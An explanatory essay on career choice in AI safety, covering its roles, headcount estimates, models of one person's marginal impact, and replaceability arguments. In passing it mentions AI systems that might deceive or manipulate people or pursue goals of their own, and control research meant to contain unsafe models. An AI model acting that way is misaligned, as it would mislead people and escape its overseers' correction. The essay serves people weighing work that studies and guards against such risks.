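# Should you work on AI safety? Personal fit, motivation and individual impact in career choice

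## What does a career in AI safety involve, and what is there to decide?

AI safety is the effort to reduce the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, by technical or political means. People do this work at AI companies, nonprofits, universities and government agencies. The field is young and small, and many people who worry about AI ask whether they should join it. This is partly an ordinary career question about ability, pay and where to live. Because they also want the job to change what happens to everyone else, they have to consider how much one more worker adds and who would do the job otherwise.

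Suppose a 28-year-old software engineer builds payment systems for a bank. Her job is secure and she likes it well enough. In September 2026 she read that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most capable AI models, over concern that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reports that public attention to the danger surged over the following days, and that chief executives in the industry added to it by calling for a slowdown. She now wonders whether to do something about the danger herself.

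She has six broad choices. She could apply for jobs in technical safety research, or in AI governance, the work on laws, policies, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. She could take a supporting role, helping to run the organisations where researchers and policy staff work. She could stay at the bank, or find a better-paid job, and donate part of her salary. She could spend a year or more preparing before deciding. She could also leave the problem to others.

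### The risk and the work

*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that recommends work in the field, presents one version of the case for worrying about AI in five steps. First, AI may come to replace human labour in the most valuable fields, including science. Second, that would transform society about as deeply as farming or steam power did. Third, the change could take decades or less, especially if AI systems take over AI research and each generation helps to build a better one. Fourth, such a fast change would bring dangers, including human extinction. Fifth, work on those dangers can succeed, but few people do it. The dangers include uncontrollable AI systems with goals of their own, small groups using an AI workforce to seize power, easier access to biological weapons, and war between great powers.

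Technical safety research tries to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* places it on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. At the empirical end, people experiment on existing models. One team might test whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as deceiving or manipulating people. Another might study why a model gives the answers it does and try to explain the reasons in terms a human can follow, which is called interpretability. Others work on control, meaning safeguards that would prevent harm even from an unsafe model. The daily work is mostly programming, and 80,000 Hours thinks a strong software engineer can apply for some of these jobs without a background in machine learning.

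Theoretical research is closer to mathematics. Researchers propose a property that a safe system should have, then look for algorithms that have it or for ways to check whether a given system does. There are fewer of these jobs, and most of the junior ones are probably in universities. Both kinds of research have contributors, who carry out the research, and leads, who propose projects and direct a team. The great majority of leads have a doctorate, which our engineer lacks.

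She may be able to get into AI security sooner, where the work is protecting AI companies and their models from intruders and thieves. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* lists it as a career path separate from research, and someone who has spent years keeping criminals out of a payment system already knows some of the work.

Governance is harder to picture because the jobs have so little in common. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview of the field's hiring, lists legal research, lobbying, compliance work inside AI companies and brokering cooperation between parties who disagree. An engineer would bring technical knowledge that most policy staff lack, but she would also face barriers unrelated to talent. Policy work usually requires living in or near Washington for American policy, or in Brussels for European policy, and some government posts require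 a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law or policy degree.

The same overview divides supporting roles into operations and fieldbuilding. Operations covers contracts, payroll, recruitment, events and other work that keeps an organisation running. Fieldbuilding means bringing people into the field and making them more useful by teaching courses, running fellowships (temporary, usually mentored programmes that train newcomers), managing researchers and advising donors. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* makes a strong case for this work, arguing that an hour of it may enable many hours of research by others. It also acknowledges that fieldbuilding pays less than technical work at the median, and that experience such as helping to organise an AI policy fellowship impresses few employers outside AI safety.

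All four kinds of employer hire for more than one of these roles. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have safety teams. Among the nonprofits, METR tests models for dangerous abilities and Redwood Research works on AI control. Berkeley, MIT, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon have academic groups. The British government has set up the AI Security Institute, and the American government has set up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The technical jobs cluster in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, though remote work has become more common.

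Her other three choices do not require a new employer, or not yet. The first is to take a well-paid job and donate a large part of the income, which advisers call earning to give. The second is to prepare for a later move. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move into technical safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year, but warns that others may need several years. The third is to leave the problem to others, which can mean doing nothing but does not have to. Rob Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, grants that most people cannot switch to full-time work on AI risk but argues that they still have influence as citizens. Wiblin says that large majorities in several countries already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but do not yet treat it as a top issue, and that politicians would respond if they did. Her present job may also give her some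 influence. *What should you do next?*, from 80,000 Hours, singles out professionals in technology, security and finance, among other fields, as people who can affect how institutions adopt AI.

### How many people do it

In 2017 a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI. By 2025 there were over a thousand, according to 80,000 Hours. The usual estimate for that year is about 1,100 full-time staff, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in other roles. It comes from listing organisations known for AI safety work and estimating how many people at each do that work.

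The method misses people who don't describe their work as AI safety, such as a professor who studies how to fool image classifiers and may be doing valuable safety research. 80,000 Hours thinks the figure may be too low for this reason and prefers "a few thousand". The list also overcounts somewhat, because it includes institutes with a wide remit where only some of the staff work on catastrophic risk.

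The newest figure, from March 2026, covers only the leading companies. Parmy Olson (2026) counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, for the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, according to a summary in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. The summary lists around 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

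These numbers are hard to reconcile with the 2025 list, which counted only about 105 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. Their safety teams are unlikely to have more than tripled in half a year, so the two counts probably include different jobs. Mentat points out that Olson didn't define "safety", and the word could cover both removing abusive content and studying whether models deceive their makers. Any total for the field therefore depends heavily on who is counted, and could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

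Even the higher estimate is small compared with the workforces of other causes. 80,000 Hours notes that a single conservation charity, the Nature Conservancy, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization has over 8,000. It infers that each newcomer to AI safety can make a bigger difference than a newcomer to a crowded field. That may be right, but headcount alone cannot establish it, because a field can be short of people and still have few places where one more would be useful.

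### The advisers and their vocabulary

80,000 Hours is named after the approximate number of hours in a working life. It grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Its publications still reflect that link. When Benjamin Hilton announced the organisation's long article on AI risk, he hoped it would serve both newcomers and "members of the EA community". 80,000 Hours publishes guides, a podcast and a job board, and gives free individual advice. BlueDot Impact, a smaller organisation, runs courses on AI safety and helps its students find careers in the field.

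Both have a stake in the answer. 80,000 Hours counts career guidance, including its own, as fieldbuilding, so the engineer who books a call will be talking to someone who wants the field to grow. The advisers are open about this, and it is no reason to ignore their advice. Their reasoning relies on a handful of terms, four of which she will meet right away.

Direct work is a job that acts on the problem itself. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is direct work, and paying the salary of the person who tests it is not. (Advisers sometimes use the phrase more narrowly, for research and policy as against fieldbuilding.)

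Career capital is anything that increases what a person can do later, such as skills, contacts, credentials and savings. If the engineer spends a year on her bank's security team, she adds to her career capital even though the year does nothing for AI safety.

Expected value is the average result of a gamble, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. A project with a 10% chance of preventing 50 accidents, and a 90% chance of preventing none, has an expected value of five accidents prevented. Arguments about AI often rely on this idea. For example, 80,000 Hours holds that people should prepare for a rapid transformation even if its probability is only 10%, because the stakes are large enough to make up for the low probability.

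Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the engineer writes a tool for testing models, and a colleague would have written an equally good one two months later. Her counterfactual impact is two months' use of the tool, however many years it is used.

80,000 Hours applies this last idea to BlueDot's courses. Nearly 1,000 former students now have full-time jobs in AI safety, but many of them were already on their way into the field. If the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join, then around 900 would have joined anyway and the courses account for nearly 100. The 10% is an unmeasured assumption, chosen to look modest. Estimates of this kind often depend heavily on one guessed number. Here, 1% would give about ten careers, and 50% would give more than 300.

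### Three questions that people run together

When the engineer asks whether she should work on AI safety, she is asking at least three things. Does the problem matter? Would she, in particular, help with it? And should she do it, all things considered?

Whether the problem matters doesn't depend on her talents, and informed people disagree about it. 80,000 Hours cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average, while people with a strong record of forecasting other events put it at 0.38%. The tournament is old for this field, and 80,000 Hours expects that both groups would now forecast powerful AI sooner and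 probably rate the danger higher. The AI scientist Yann LeCun has called worries about extinction "preposterous", and Gary Marcus, Andrew Ng and Melanie Mitchell are sceptical too. She also has to compare AI with other problems, because a person can think the risk from AI is serious and still judge that factory farming, say, is a better problem to devote a career to.

Even if she decides that the risk is real and pressing, whether she would reduce it depends on how good she would be at the available jobs and on whether the work itself does any good, which people in the field dispute. In its guide, 80,000 Hours warns newcomers that whatever they work on, they will probably find someone who thinks it useless, and that some researchers believe certain approaches increase the danger. It also says that a person's impact depends mainly on their fit with the role, and advises anyone who would fit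 better in another field to work there instead.

Someone might be good at AI safety work and still have sufficient reason to decline it. Perhaps her father is ill and the nearest employer is in London, four hours away. Perhaps she can't afford a year of temporary contracts, or she would be unhappy. How much these reasons should weigh against the good she could do is a moral question, and she can't settle it by forecasting AI risk or testing her programming skills.

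The answers can combine in almost any way. Someone who thinks the talk of extinction is overblown may reasonably take a job at the AI Security Institute, because the work is interesting and testing models is useful however likely extinction is. Someone else may be certain of the danger but have nothing to offer that the field can use at present. People go wrong when they let one answer influence another. A reader alarmed by the 5% in Grace's survey may apply for research jobs without asking whether research suits them. Conversely, someone who does not want to leave home may start to find the sceptics more convincing without noticing why.

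## How much difference does one more person make?

The few thousand people working on AI safety may, between them, have some chance of preventing a catastrophe. In 2022, Jordan Taylor, a doctoral student who simulated quantum systems and was thinking of moving into AI safety, estimated how much each person contributes to that chance. He published the estimates on the Effective Altruism Forum in a table called *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions*.

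Each column of the table represents a set of opinions, with the least favourable to safety work on the left. The inputs include the chance that someone builds AI that can outdo very effective people at most useful work, the chance that its goals differ from the ones its makers intended, and the chance that safety researchers avert disaster if they do differ. Taylor also guessed how many people would work on the problem over the following twenty years and how many lives depended on the result. Taylor deliberately used slow forecasts, giving such AI only about a 20% chance of arriving within twenty years, to see how far an opinion would have to shift before the career stopped looking worthwhile.

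In the scenarios where safety work could matter, Taylor gave the researchers as a group a 10% chance of averting disaster, then divided that by their number. If there are 1,000 of them, each gets credit for a 1 in 10,000 chance. Even a much smaller chance, multiplied by everyone alive or everyone who might ever live, comes to a great many lives. Taylor concluded that someone could find the work unimportant only if they were confident that the field will be well staffed, that its work is very unlikely to help, and that humanity will almost certainly go extinct soon anyway.

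The largest figures in the table depend on counting future generations, so a reader who doubts that merely possible people matter morally might reject the conclusion. Taylor replied that this reader would need to give less than 0.01% credence to every moral theory on which such people do matter, and that counting only the present generation is enough to support the conclusion in all but the two most sceptical columns.

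One commenter made the more practical objection that preventing pandemics also protects future generations. The same multiplication therefore makes a career in biosecurity look tremendous too, and a huge absolute figure doesn't help anyone choose between the two. Taylor agreed and explained that the intended comparison was with an ordinary academic career. So the engineer at the bank can use the table to compare AI safety with payment systems, but not with everything else she might do for the world.

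### The average and the margin

Another commenter found a fault in the division itself. Doubling a field from 500 people to 1,000 probably does not double its chance of success, because the first 500 will have done much of the most useful work. If 500 people would have a 9% chance of averting disaster and 1,000 would have a 10% chance, Taylor's method divides the 10% by 1,000, which gives 1 chance in 10,000 per person. But the second 500 people added only one percentage point between them, or 1 chance in 50,000 each.

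The first figure is the average contribution. The second is more relevant to someone deciding whether to join, because it is close to the marginal contribution, which is what one additional person adds. Taylor accepted the point and added a correction to the spreadsheet, based on the user's estimate of how much worse the field would do at half its size.

The commenter proposed thinking in doublings. Suppose that every doubling of the total effort removes the same amount of risk, and call that amount *r*. A field that has grown from one career to *N* careers has doubled log₂ *N* times, so in total it has removed

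*r* × log₂ *N* = *r* × ln *N* / ln 2

where ln is the natural logarithm. One further career takes the field from *N* to *N* + 1 and removes an extra *r* × ln(1 + 1/*N*) / ln 2. When *N* is large, ln(1 + 1/*N*) is almost exactly 1/*N*, so one more career removes about

*r* / (*N* ln 2)

Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point, and that *N* is 5,000 careers. One more career then lowers the risk by 0.01 / (5,000 × 0.693), or about 2.9 in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that is about 23,000 lives in expectation. This figure is an average over possible outcomes. The engineer would have roughly a 1 in 350,000 chance of making the difference between survival and extinction, and would otherwise make no difference.

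The average effect per career is much larger than the effect of adding one more. Growing from one career to 5,000 takes 12.3 doublings, which remove 12.3 percentage points of risk. Shared equally, that is about 25 in a million per career, or 197,000 lives. The average is always ln *N* times the marginal effect, which is about 8.5 times for a field of this size. If the model is right, dividing the field's total effect by its headcount overstates a newcomer's effect by that factor.

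| Risk removed by each doubling (*r*) | Careers in the field (*N*) | Effect of one more career | Expected lives, of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 1,000 | 14 in a million | 115,000 |
| 1 percentage point | 5,000 | 2.9 in a million | 23,000 |
| 1 percentage point | 20,000 | 0.7 in a million | 5,800 |
| 0.1 points | 5,000 | 0.3 in a million | 2,300 |
| 0.02 points | 5,000 | 0.06 in a million | 460 |

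The answer is proportional to *r* and inversely proportional to *N*, so any error in counting the people in the field causes a similar-sized error in the answer. *N* should include people who will join later, since their work will also count before the danger passes or arrives.

The value of *r* depends partly on how dangerous AI is. The commenter suggested that a doubling might remove 5% to 10% of the risk. If the risk is 20%, then 5% of it is one percentage point, as in the example. If the risk is 0.38%, as the seasoned forecasters estimated in the 2022 tournament, then 5% of it is about 0.02 points, the bottom row of the table. So two people can agree on the share of the risk that a doubling would remove and still differ by a factor of about fifty on how much a career in safety research achieves. The formula also assumes that the newcomer is about as productive as the average person in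 the field and that nobody else would have filled the position.

### Why doublings?

*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), by Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a reason for assuming that each doubling of effort is worth the same. It considers a problem that stays completely unsolved until total effort reaches some threshold, and is completely solved after that. If people knew the threshold, they would know exactly when extra work was pointless. For a problem like building an economical fusion reactor, they don't know it even to the nearest power of ten.

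Someone who knows that little might reasonably think the threshold is as likely to lie between 100 and 1,000 careers as between 1,000 and 10,000. On that assumption, every doubling of effort has the same chance of reaching the threshold. If *x* is the least effort that could solve the problem and *y* is the most it could require, the chance of success by the time effort reaches *z* is ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*).

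Suppose making AI safe takes between 100 and a million careers of work, and each doubling within that range is equally likely to bring the solution. The range contains 13.3 doublings, so each has about a 7.5% chance. If the solution would remove a 13% risk, each doubling lowers the expected risk by about one percentage point, which is the value of *r* in the worked example. Someone who thinks it just as likely that no amount of work would be enough would halve that figure.

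AI safety contains many separate problems, and in a later essay Cotton-Barratt proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for whole fields. If the difficulty of a field's problems ranges over several powers of ten, and the harder ones are on the whole no more valuable, then researchers will solve the easier ones first and have to keep doubling their effort to progress at the same rate.

Some historical evidence is consistent with equal returns to each doubling of resources. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries had arrived at a steady pace while the resources spent on science grew exponentially. Approvals of new drugs in the United States have followed a similar pattern, though that may have other causes.

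The law is least reliable at the beginning and end of a field, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledged, and AI safety is near its beginning. Roland Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in young ones. Under a square-root rule, one more person adds half the average contribution instead of an eighth or a ninth of it. If 5,000 careers still removed 12.3 points of risk in all, one more would be worth about 98,000 lives instead of 23,000. But counting eminent contributors is a crude way to measure progress, and it seems unwise to quadruple an estimate on that basis.

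### Teams, growth and guesswork

A smooth curve also misrepresents how people work. One commenter on Taylor's table pointed out that a brilliant researcher might be a hundred times better than everyone else and still have no hope of making AI safe alone, while a company of such people might manage it. The doubling rule doesn't allow for this. A hundredfold increase is about seven doublings, and if each removes 5% to 10% of the remaining risk, about half to 70% of the original risk remains. The commenter thought the right hundredfold increase, organised in the right way, might do far better.

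In the extreme case, a project needs ten people, is worthless with nine, and gains nothing from an eleventh. The tenth person to join is worth the entire project, while the fourth is worth nothing unless six more follow. Someone who doesn't know how many people have already joined can average over the possibilities, which is how Cotton-Barratt gets a smooth curve from a problem with a sharp threshold. But the engineer can ask a prospective employer what the team can't do now and whether hiring her would change that. The answer may be very different from the formula's average, and it is much better evidence about her own case.

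Growth also complicates the sum. Much of the work that is not done now would only be delayed, like the testing tool that a colleague would have written two months later, but Taylor's division treats it all as lost. How much the delay matters depends on when people need the results. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) pointed out in a technical report that if the solution is needed early, fewer people will have had time to work on it, so each unit of work counts for more. In the formula, this means a smaller *N*. If total effort by the deadline is 2,000 careers instead of 5,000, each full career is worth two and a half times as much.

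But an early deadline also leaves less time to contribute. In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) calculated this for a student graduating in 2029 who expected AI to overtake human researchers around 2033. That leaves 3.6 years of work, which Hazem discounted to 1.7 years of average research because beginners produce less. The field's total is about 15,000 years, so the student would contribute 1 part in 8,800.

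Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, was choosing between working on AI safety and starting a company to give away the proceeds. Hazem estimated the impact of AI safety work, trying to keep every assumption modest. The assumptions included a 0.75% risk of catastrophe, a 5% cut in that risk per doubling, and a 30% chance that the student's work would not have happened otherwise. The result was equivalent to donating about $5 million a year to the global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends.

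A member of the forecasting group Samotsvety then pointed out that the group's published figure was 25%, not the 0.75% attributed to it. Using 25% would make the answer about thirty times larger if nothing else changed. Hazem left the article unchanged and now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. But it is less sceptical than it looks, because it counts about 90 billion present and future people. Counting only the 8 billion now alive would cut the answer from $5 million a year to around $450,000.

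Most of the inputs are based on at least a survey or a forecast, but the 5% is based only on the comment on Taylor's table. Hazem wrote that nobody has measured how much safety research helps, and called it the parameter that inspired the least confidence.

*Estimates of the Expected Utility Gain of AI Safety Research* shows the effect of this uncertainty by applying one method to two sets of inputs. The pessimistic inputs are 10,000 researchers and a 1% chance that twenty years of work will reduce the risk by 1%, which works out to a year of work per life saved. The middle inputs are 2,500 researchers and a 50% chance that five years of work will reduce the risk by 5%, which works out to five minutes per life. Both estimates divide the field's total impact by its number of researchers, so under the logarithmic model a newcomer would need eight or nine times as long to save a life in each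 case.

*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* argues that nobody knows how effective the work is, and that people early in their careers should reconsider going straight into it. It does not argue that the work is bad. The commenter who raised the example of the brilliant researcher went further, and doubted that anyone could write down a real production function, meaning a rule for how much safety a given amount of talent produces.

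They are right about how little we know, but the expected benefit may still be large. Suppose the engineer thinks a doubling is equally likely to remove one percentage point of risk or none. Her expected value for *r* is then half a point, which halves the estimate of 23,000 lives to about 11,500. The figure would be close to zero only if she were nearly sure that the work is useless, or thought there was a serious chance that it makes matters worse.

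The ignorance does justify distrusting the exact figure. An estimate built from guesses will often be too high, especially if the person making it hopes for a reason to act, so she should adjust it down towards what ambitious attempts to change the world usually achieve, which is not much. The ignorance also limits what she can use the estimate for. If she is comparing two research jobs, *r* affects both and largely cancels out, so she can concentrate on what differs between them. But it doesn't cancel out when she compares a research job with work on malaria, and the result may reflect little more than the value she picked for *r*.

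### Tiny chances of enormous effects

Some people hear "1 chance in 350,000 of saving everyone" and consider changing careers. Others suspect a trick, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. In the thought experiment, an unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you tomorrow by using magical powers to save a thousand lives. You don't believe him, so he raises the offer to a billion lives, then to a trillion trillion. However little you trust him, he can name a number so large that handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it. Someone who always follows expected value would have to hand it over, and do the same for the next mugger who made such an offer.

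A small probability is not enough to show that the engineer is being mugged. If 350,000 households each buy a smoke alarm and one of the alarms saves a family, none of the households was foolish to buy one. The mugger's offer is suspicious because he can raise the stakes at will and there is no evidence that he has any powers. In the worked example, the stakes are the people now alive, a number that no advocate of AI safety can inflate, and the chance is one person's part in a joint effort that lowers the risk by 12 points. If all 5,000 people stayed out because their own chance was negligible, the risk would remain 12 points higher.

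The comparison with smoke alarms makes her case look stronger than it is in one respect. Insurers have records of millions of fires, and some alarms visibly work every year, whereas the future of AI happens once, for everyone, and the 5,000 careers either change the outcome or they don't. She may prefer a job in which she will almost certainly help someone to one in which she will almost certainly help no one. That preference is coherent, and many generous people share it. But it is a preference about her own role, because for everyone else the risk falls by the same amount whether or not she ever finds out who lowered it.

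The objection is much stronger when the number of lives has no upper limit. Taylor argued that people should take account of futures in which humanity spreads through the universe or runs minds on computers, unless they give those futures a probability below about 1 in 10⁵⁰. No evidence could help anyone tell 1 in 10⁴⁰ from 1 in 10⁶⁰. The result of the calculation would depend entirely on which one they chose, so in this case the reasoning does resemble the mugger's.

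It also has some force at the bottom end of the ordinary estimates. With *r* at a hundredth of a percentage point and 20,000 careers in the field, one more career lowers the risk by 7 in a billion. That still works out to nearly 60 lives, more than most people ever save. But nobody knows enough about AI safety to distinguish a reduction that small from zero, or from an equally small increase. An estimate of a few in a million deserves to be taken seriously if it rests on a specific account of how the engineer's work would help, but without one, the number of lives saved is only a guess multiplied by a large population.

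### What a worker gets to see

Even if she joins and the favourable figures are correct, she should expect to finish her career without any sign that she reduced the risk. Taylor noted that most of the expected value lies outside the most likely scenario, so the work will probably look less impactful in hindsight than it did in advance.

Even success would be hard to recognise. If the next few decades pass without a catastrophe, the reason may be that safety research worked, but it may equally be that AI was never going to be so dangerous, or that a team elsewhere did the decisive work. A safety researcher cannot observe what would have happened without her. Doctors also can't be sure which of their patients would have recovered anyway, but they treat thousands of people and can consult trials that compare treated and untreated patients.

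She will see more modest results, such as a company adopting a test she wrote, a younger colleague thanking her, or other researchers citing her paper. These are worth having and are fair evidence that she is good at her job and that people find her work useful. But they are very weak evidence about whether the chance of extinction is lower, and if she relies on them for encouragement, she may start choosing work that produces them. Fixing a flaw that customers will notice this month is more satisfying than fixing one that might never appear, even when the second would do far more damage if it did.

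## Would someone else do the job just as well?

The estimate of 23,000 lives assumed that the engineer would add one career to the field, but she may not. If she takes a job at METR and the person who would otherwise have had it goes to an advertising company, the field has as many people as before. She has added only the difference between her work and that person's.

The philosopher William MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) makes this point with the example of Sophie, a graduate who could work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country. Suppose she would save ten lives a week. Charity jobs attract many applicants, so if Sophie turns this one down, the charity will hire someone else, who might be slightly less efficient and save nine. Sophie would save ten people a week herself, but nine a week would have survived without her, so the difference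 she makes is one life a week.

MacAskill was comparing charity work with taking a high-paying job and donating most of the pay, and replaceability was one of four arguments for donating. 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill had helped to found, applied the same idea to harmful jobs in its early days. In *The replaceability effect*, it used the idea to consider whether someone could become a banker to give money away.

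The figure of nine is only an illustration. In the same paper, MacAskill guessed that half the benefit of a typical charity job would happen anyway, which would leave Sophie with five lives a week. He adds in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complicated than in the example. These complications change the answer a great deal.

### Where the runner-up goes

The example leaves out what happens to the other doctor after Sophie takes the job. A real runner-up would look for work elsewhere, and might get a job that would otherwise have gone to a third person, who would then have to look too. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Benjamin Todd (2012), another founder of 80,000 Hours, called the comparison with the immediate replacement the Simple Analysis. He rejected it because it leaves out this chain, the "Iteration Effect", and proposed a Sophisticated Analysis that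 adds up the consequences of every step.

*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* follows such a chain through three charities that all need software developers. The table below follows Sophie's chain and includes a fourth charity that cannot find anyone. The numbers for everyone after the runner-up are invented.

| Charity | Lives saved a week if Sophie stays away | Lives saved a week if Sophie joins | Gain |
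|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, by the runner-up | 10, by Sophie | 1 |
| B | 8, by a third doctor | 9, by the runner-up | 1 |
| C | 7, by a fourth doctor | 8, by the third | 1 |
| D | 0, because the post is empty | 7, by the fourth | 7 |

The total gain is ten lives a week, the same as if nobody could have replaced Sophie. If Charity D did not exist and the fourth doctor gave up charity work, the gain would be three. In both cases, comparing Sophie with the runner-up understates what she adds, and the size of the error depends on what people at the far end of the chain do.

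If the jobs are equally important, the people in the middle of the chain cancel out, and Sophie adds her own ten lives minus the seven that the doctor who leaves would have saved. So one proposal is to skip the chain and compare oneself directly with the least able person who would still get into the field. Baseball statisticians rate players similarly, by how many more games a team wins with them than with the substitute it would otherwise call up.

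The proposal corrects an easy mistake in choosing between fields. If everyone a person displaces just moves down a place, the gap between her and the runner-up has no special importance. Someone who judges by that gap will tend to prefer small fields, because neighbours in the ranking are usually further apart among ten doctors than among a thousand.

The comparison with baseball is imperfect, though. A team that loses a player has to field another in the next game, while an employer may search for months. Jobs further down the chain may also matter less, which makes it less important who does them. And the engineer would have to decide which group of workers to compare herself with. If she gets a safety job ahead of another bank programmer, and he goes back to the bank, the relevant comparison is with him, even if banking has many weaker programmers.

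The chain is also worth less to Sophie if the people in it don't share her values. Suppose she cares mainly about AI and takes a job at a charity that gives career advice on several causes. The runner-up may go to work on farm animal welfare. That may be an excellent use of his time, but she would give it less weight. In the table, one of the ten lives comes from Sophie's own post and nine come from other people's moves. If she valued their work at a tenth of her own, her total would fall from 10 to 1.9.

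A candidate can also make a larger difference if her values differ from those of the person who would otherwise get the job. A party-political adviser who would support a safety law may be competing with someone equally capable who would try to stop it. If she turned the job down, the law would lose her support, and the person hired instead would work against it.

### Whether there is one more job

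The reasoning so far treats the number of jobs as fixed, apart from the occasional vacancy. In an ordinary labour market, the number rises when more people want to work, because extra workers push wages down and employers respond by hiring more people. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* uses the standard supply and demand model to consider how many jobs are created when one more person offers to work in a field.

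The answer depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand, *e_d*, is the percentage by which employers increase their staff when wages fall by 1%. The elasticity of supply, *e_s*, is the percentage of workers who leave the field when wages fall by 1%. Wages settle at the level where new jobs and departures together make room for all the newcomers, so the number of extra jobs per extra worker is

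*e_d* / (*e_d* + *e_s*)

Suppose a field has 1,000 workers, and the wage elasticity of demand for them (*e_d*) is 1 and of supply (*e_s*) is 0.5. If 30 more people join, wages fall by 2%. Employers then create 20 jobs and 10 existing workers leave, which makes room for all 30 newcomers. The field grows by 20 workers, or 0.67 per newcomer.

If 1,000 extra workers would create 670 jobs, one extra worker would create 0.67 jobs on average, even though no employer cuts wages because of a single application. Usually she changes nothing, but occasionally her application leads an employer to hire when it otherwise wouldn't have.

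80,000 Hours puts the figure below 0.5 for banking and consultancy, because people in those jobs can easily move to other industries when pay falls. It suggests between 0.5 and 1 for charities, because people who strongly want to do the work will stay for less money. The figure is close to zero where there is a quota. Britain, for example, has a roughly fixed number of medical school places, so each student who gets one keeps another out.

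These are informed guesses, because economists have rarely measured both elasticities for a particular occupation. Two studies estimated how readily nurses respond to a single hospital's wages. One put the elasticity of supply at 1.3 to 3.8, and the other at 0.1. If *e_d* is 1, the first estimate implies 0.2 to 0.4 extra jobs per worker, and the second implies 0.9.

Many people badly want to work in AI safety, as in the charity sector, which would suggest a figure above a half. But a nonprofit with a grant for two researchers will probably hire two whether 50 people apply or 500, and it won't lower the salary because more people applied. An extra applicant enlarges the field only if the employer can find money for a third post, or if funders see that good people are available and pay for more posts next year. That may well happen, but it takes longer than a wage cut and depends on a few funders.

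The model also assumes that all workers are about equally good, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. It can estimate how many people will do the work, but it leaves out differences in how well they do it, such as one person saving ten lives where another would save nine.

### Employers who would rather leave the post empty

Some employers practise threshold hiring, which means they hire every qualified person they can find instead of filling a fixed number of posts. Ben Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, gave the example of Jane Street, a trading firm. If someone who joined a firm like that had stayed away, it would have had one employee fewer. In the formula, threshold hiring is equivalent to an infinite *e_d*, so each new worker creates one whole job.

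Paul Christiano, who later became a well-known AI safety researcher, doubted this in a comment on the essay. The firm must have set its hiring bar somewhere, probably taking into account how crowded its industry is. As more people enter finance, firms can be choosier, so someone who would have cleared the bar last year falls short this year. No one can identify the person who lost out, but the long-run effect is much closer to the ordinary model than it looks from inside the firm.

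Kuhn also argued that hiring is so opaque that replaceability is usually impossible to assess. Christiano agreed that many people in effective altruism made their analysis worse by invoking the idea. But he didn't think ignorance was a reason to assume that one more applicant means one more worker. Without better information, he would fall back on the elasticities.

Christiano's objection is convincing for finance, which has many firms and many applicants. It is weaker in a field of a few thousand people where employers reject candidates because nobody has time to train them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes such a case at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. It was looking for grantmakers, the staff who find and judge projects for it to fund. In May 2026 it extended the deadline because too few people had applied, and the announcement said that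 an application could change how many people it could hire. Recruiters have good reason to say this, but they don't usually extend a deadline when they already have the people they want.

A job can attract many applicants and still go unfilled. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many openings for generalists, the people who run operations and programmes, attract hundreds of applications, but almost none of the applicants meet the employer's expectations. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, took the large number of applicants as a sign that the field already has the workers it needs. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied that applicants with great credentials often lack the skills or knowledge of the field that a job requires. Both can be right about different jobs, so the engineer can't infer much from the number of applicants about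 how easily she could be replaced.

### How much better is the first choice?

Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* covered 25 people at a meeting of organisations that build and support effective altruism. It asked how much money their organisation would need to receive for them to be as happy hiring their second choice as their first. The average was $88,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one. To be as happy leaving the post empty, they would need an average of $272,222 for a junior post and $1,450,000 for a senior one.

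At face value, these figures mean that an organisation loses about a third of a hire's value when it has to take its second choice. In Sophie's terms, the runner-up would save nearly seven lives a week instead of nine. The median value of a second-choice junior hire was $95,000, which Rethink Priorities notes may be roughly the cost of hiring someone. If so, the second choice was barely worth hiring for many of these employers, which may help explain why some posts stay empty.

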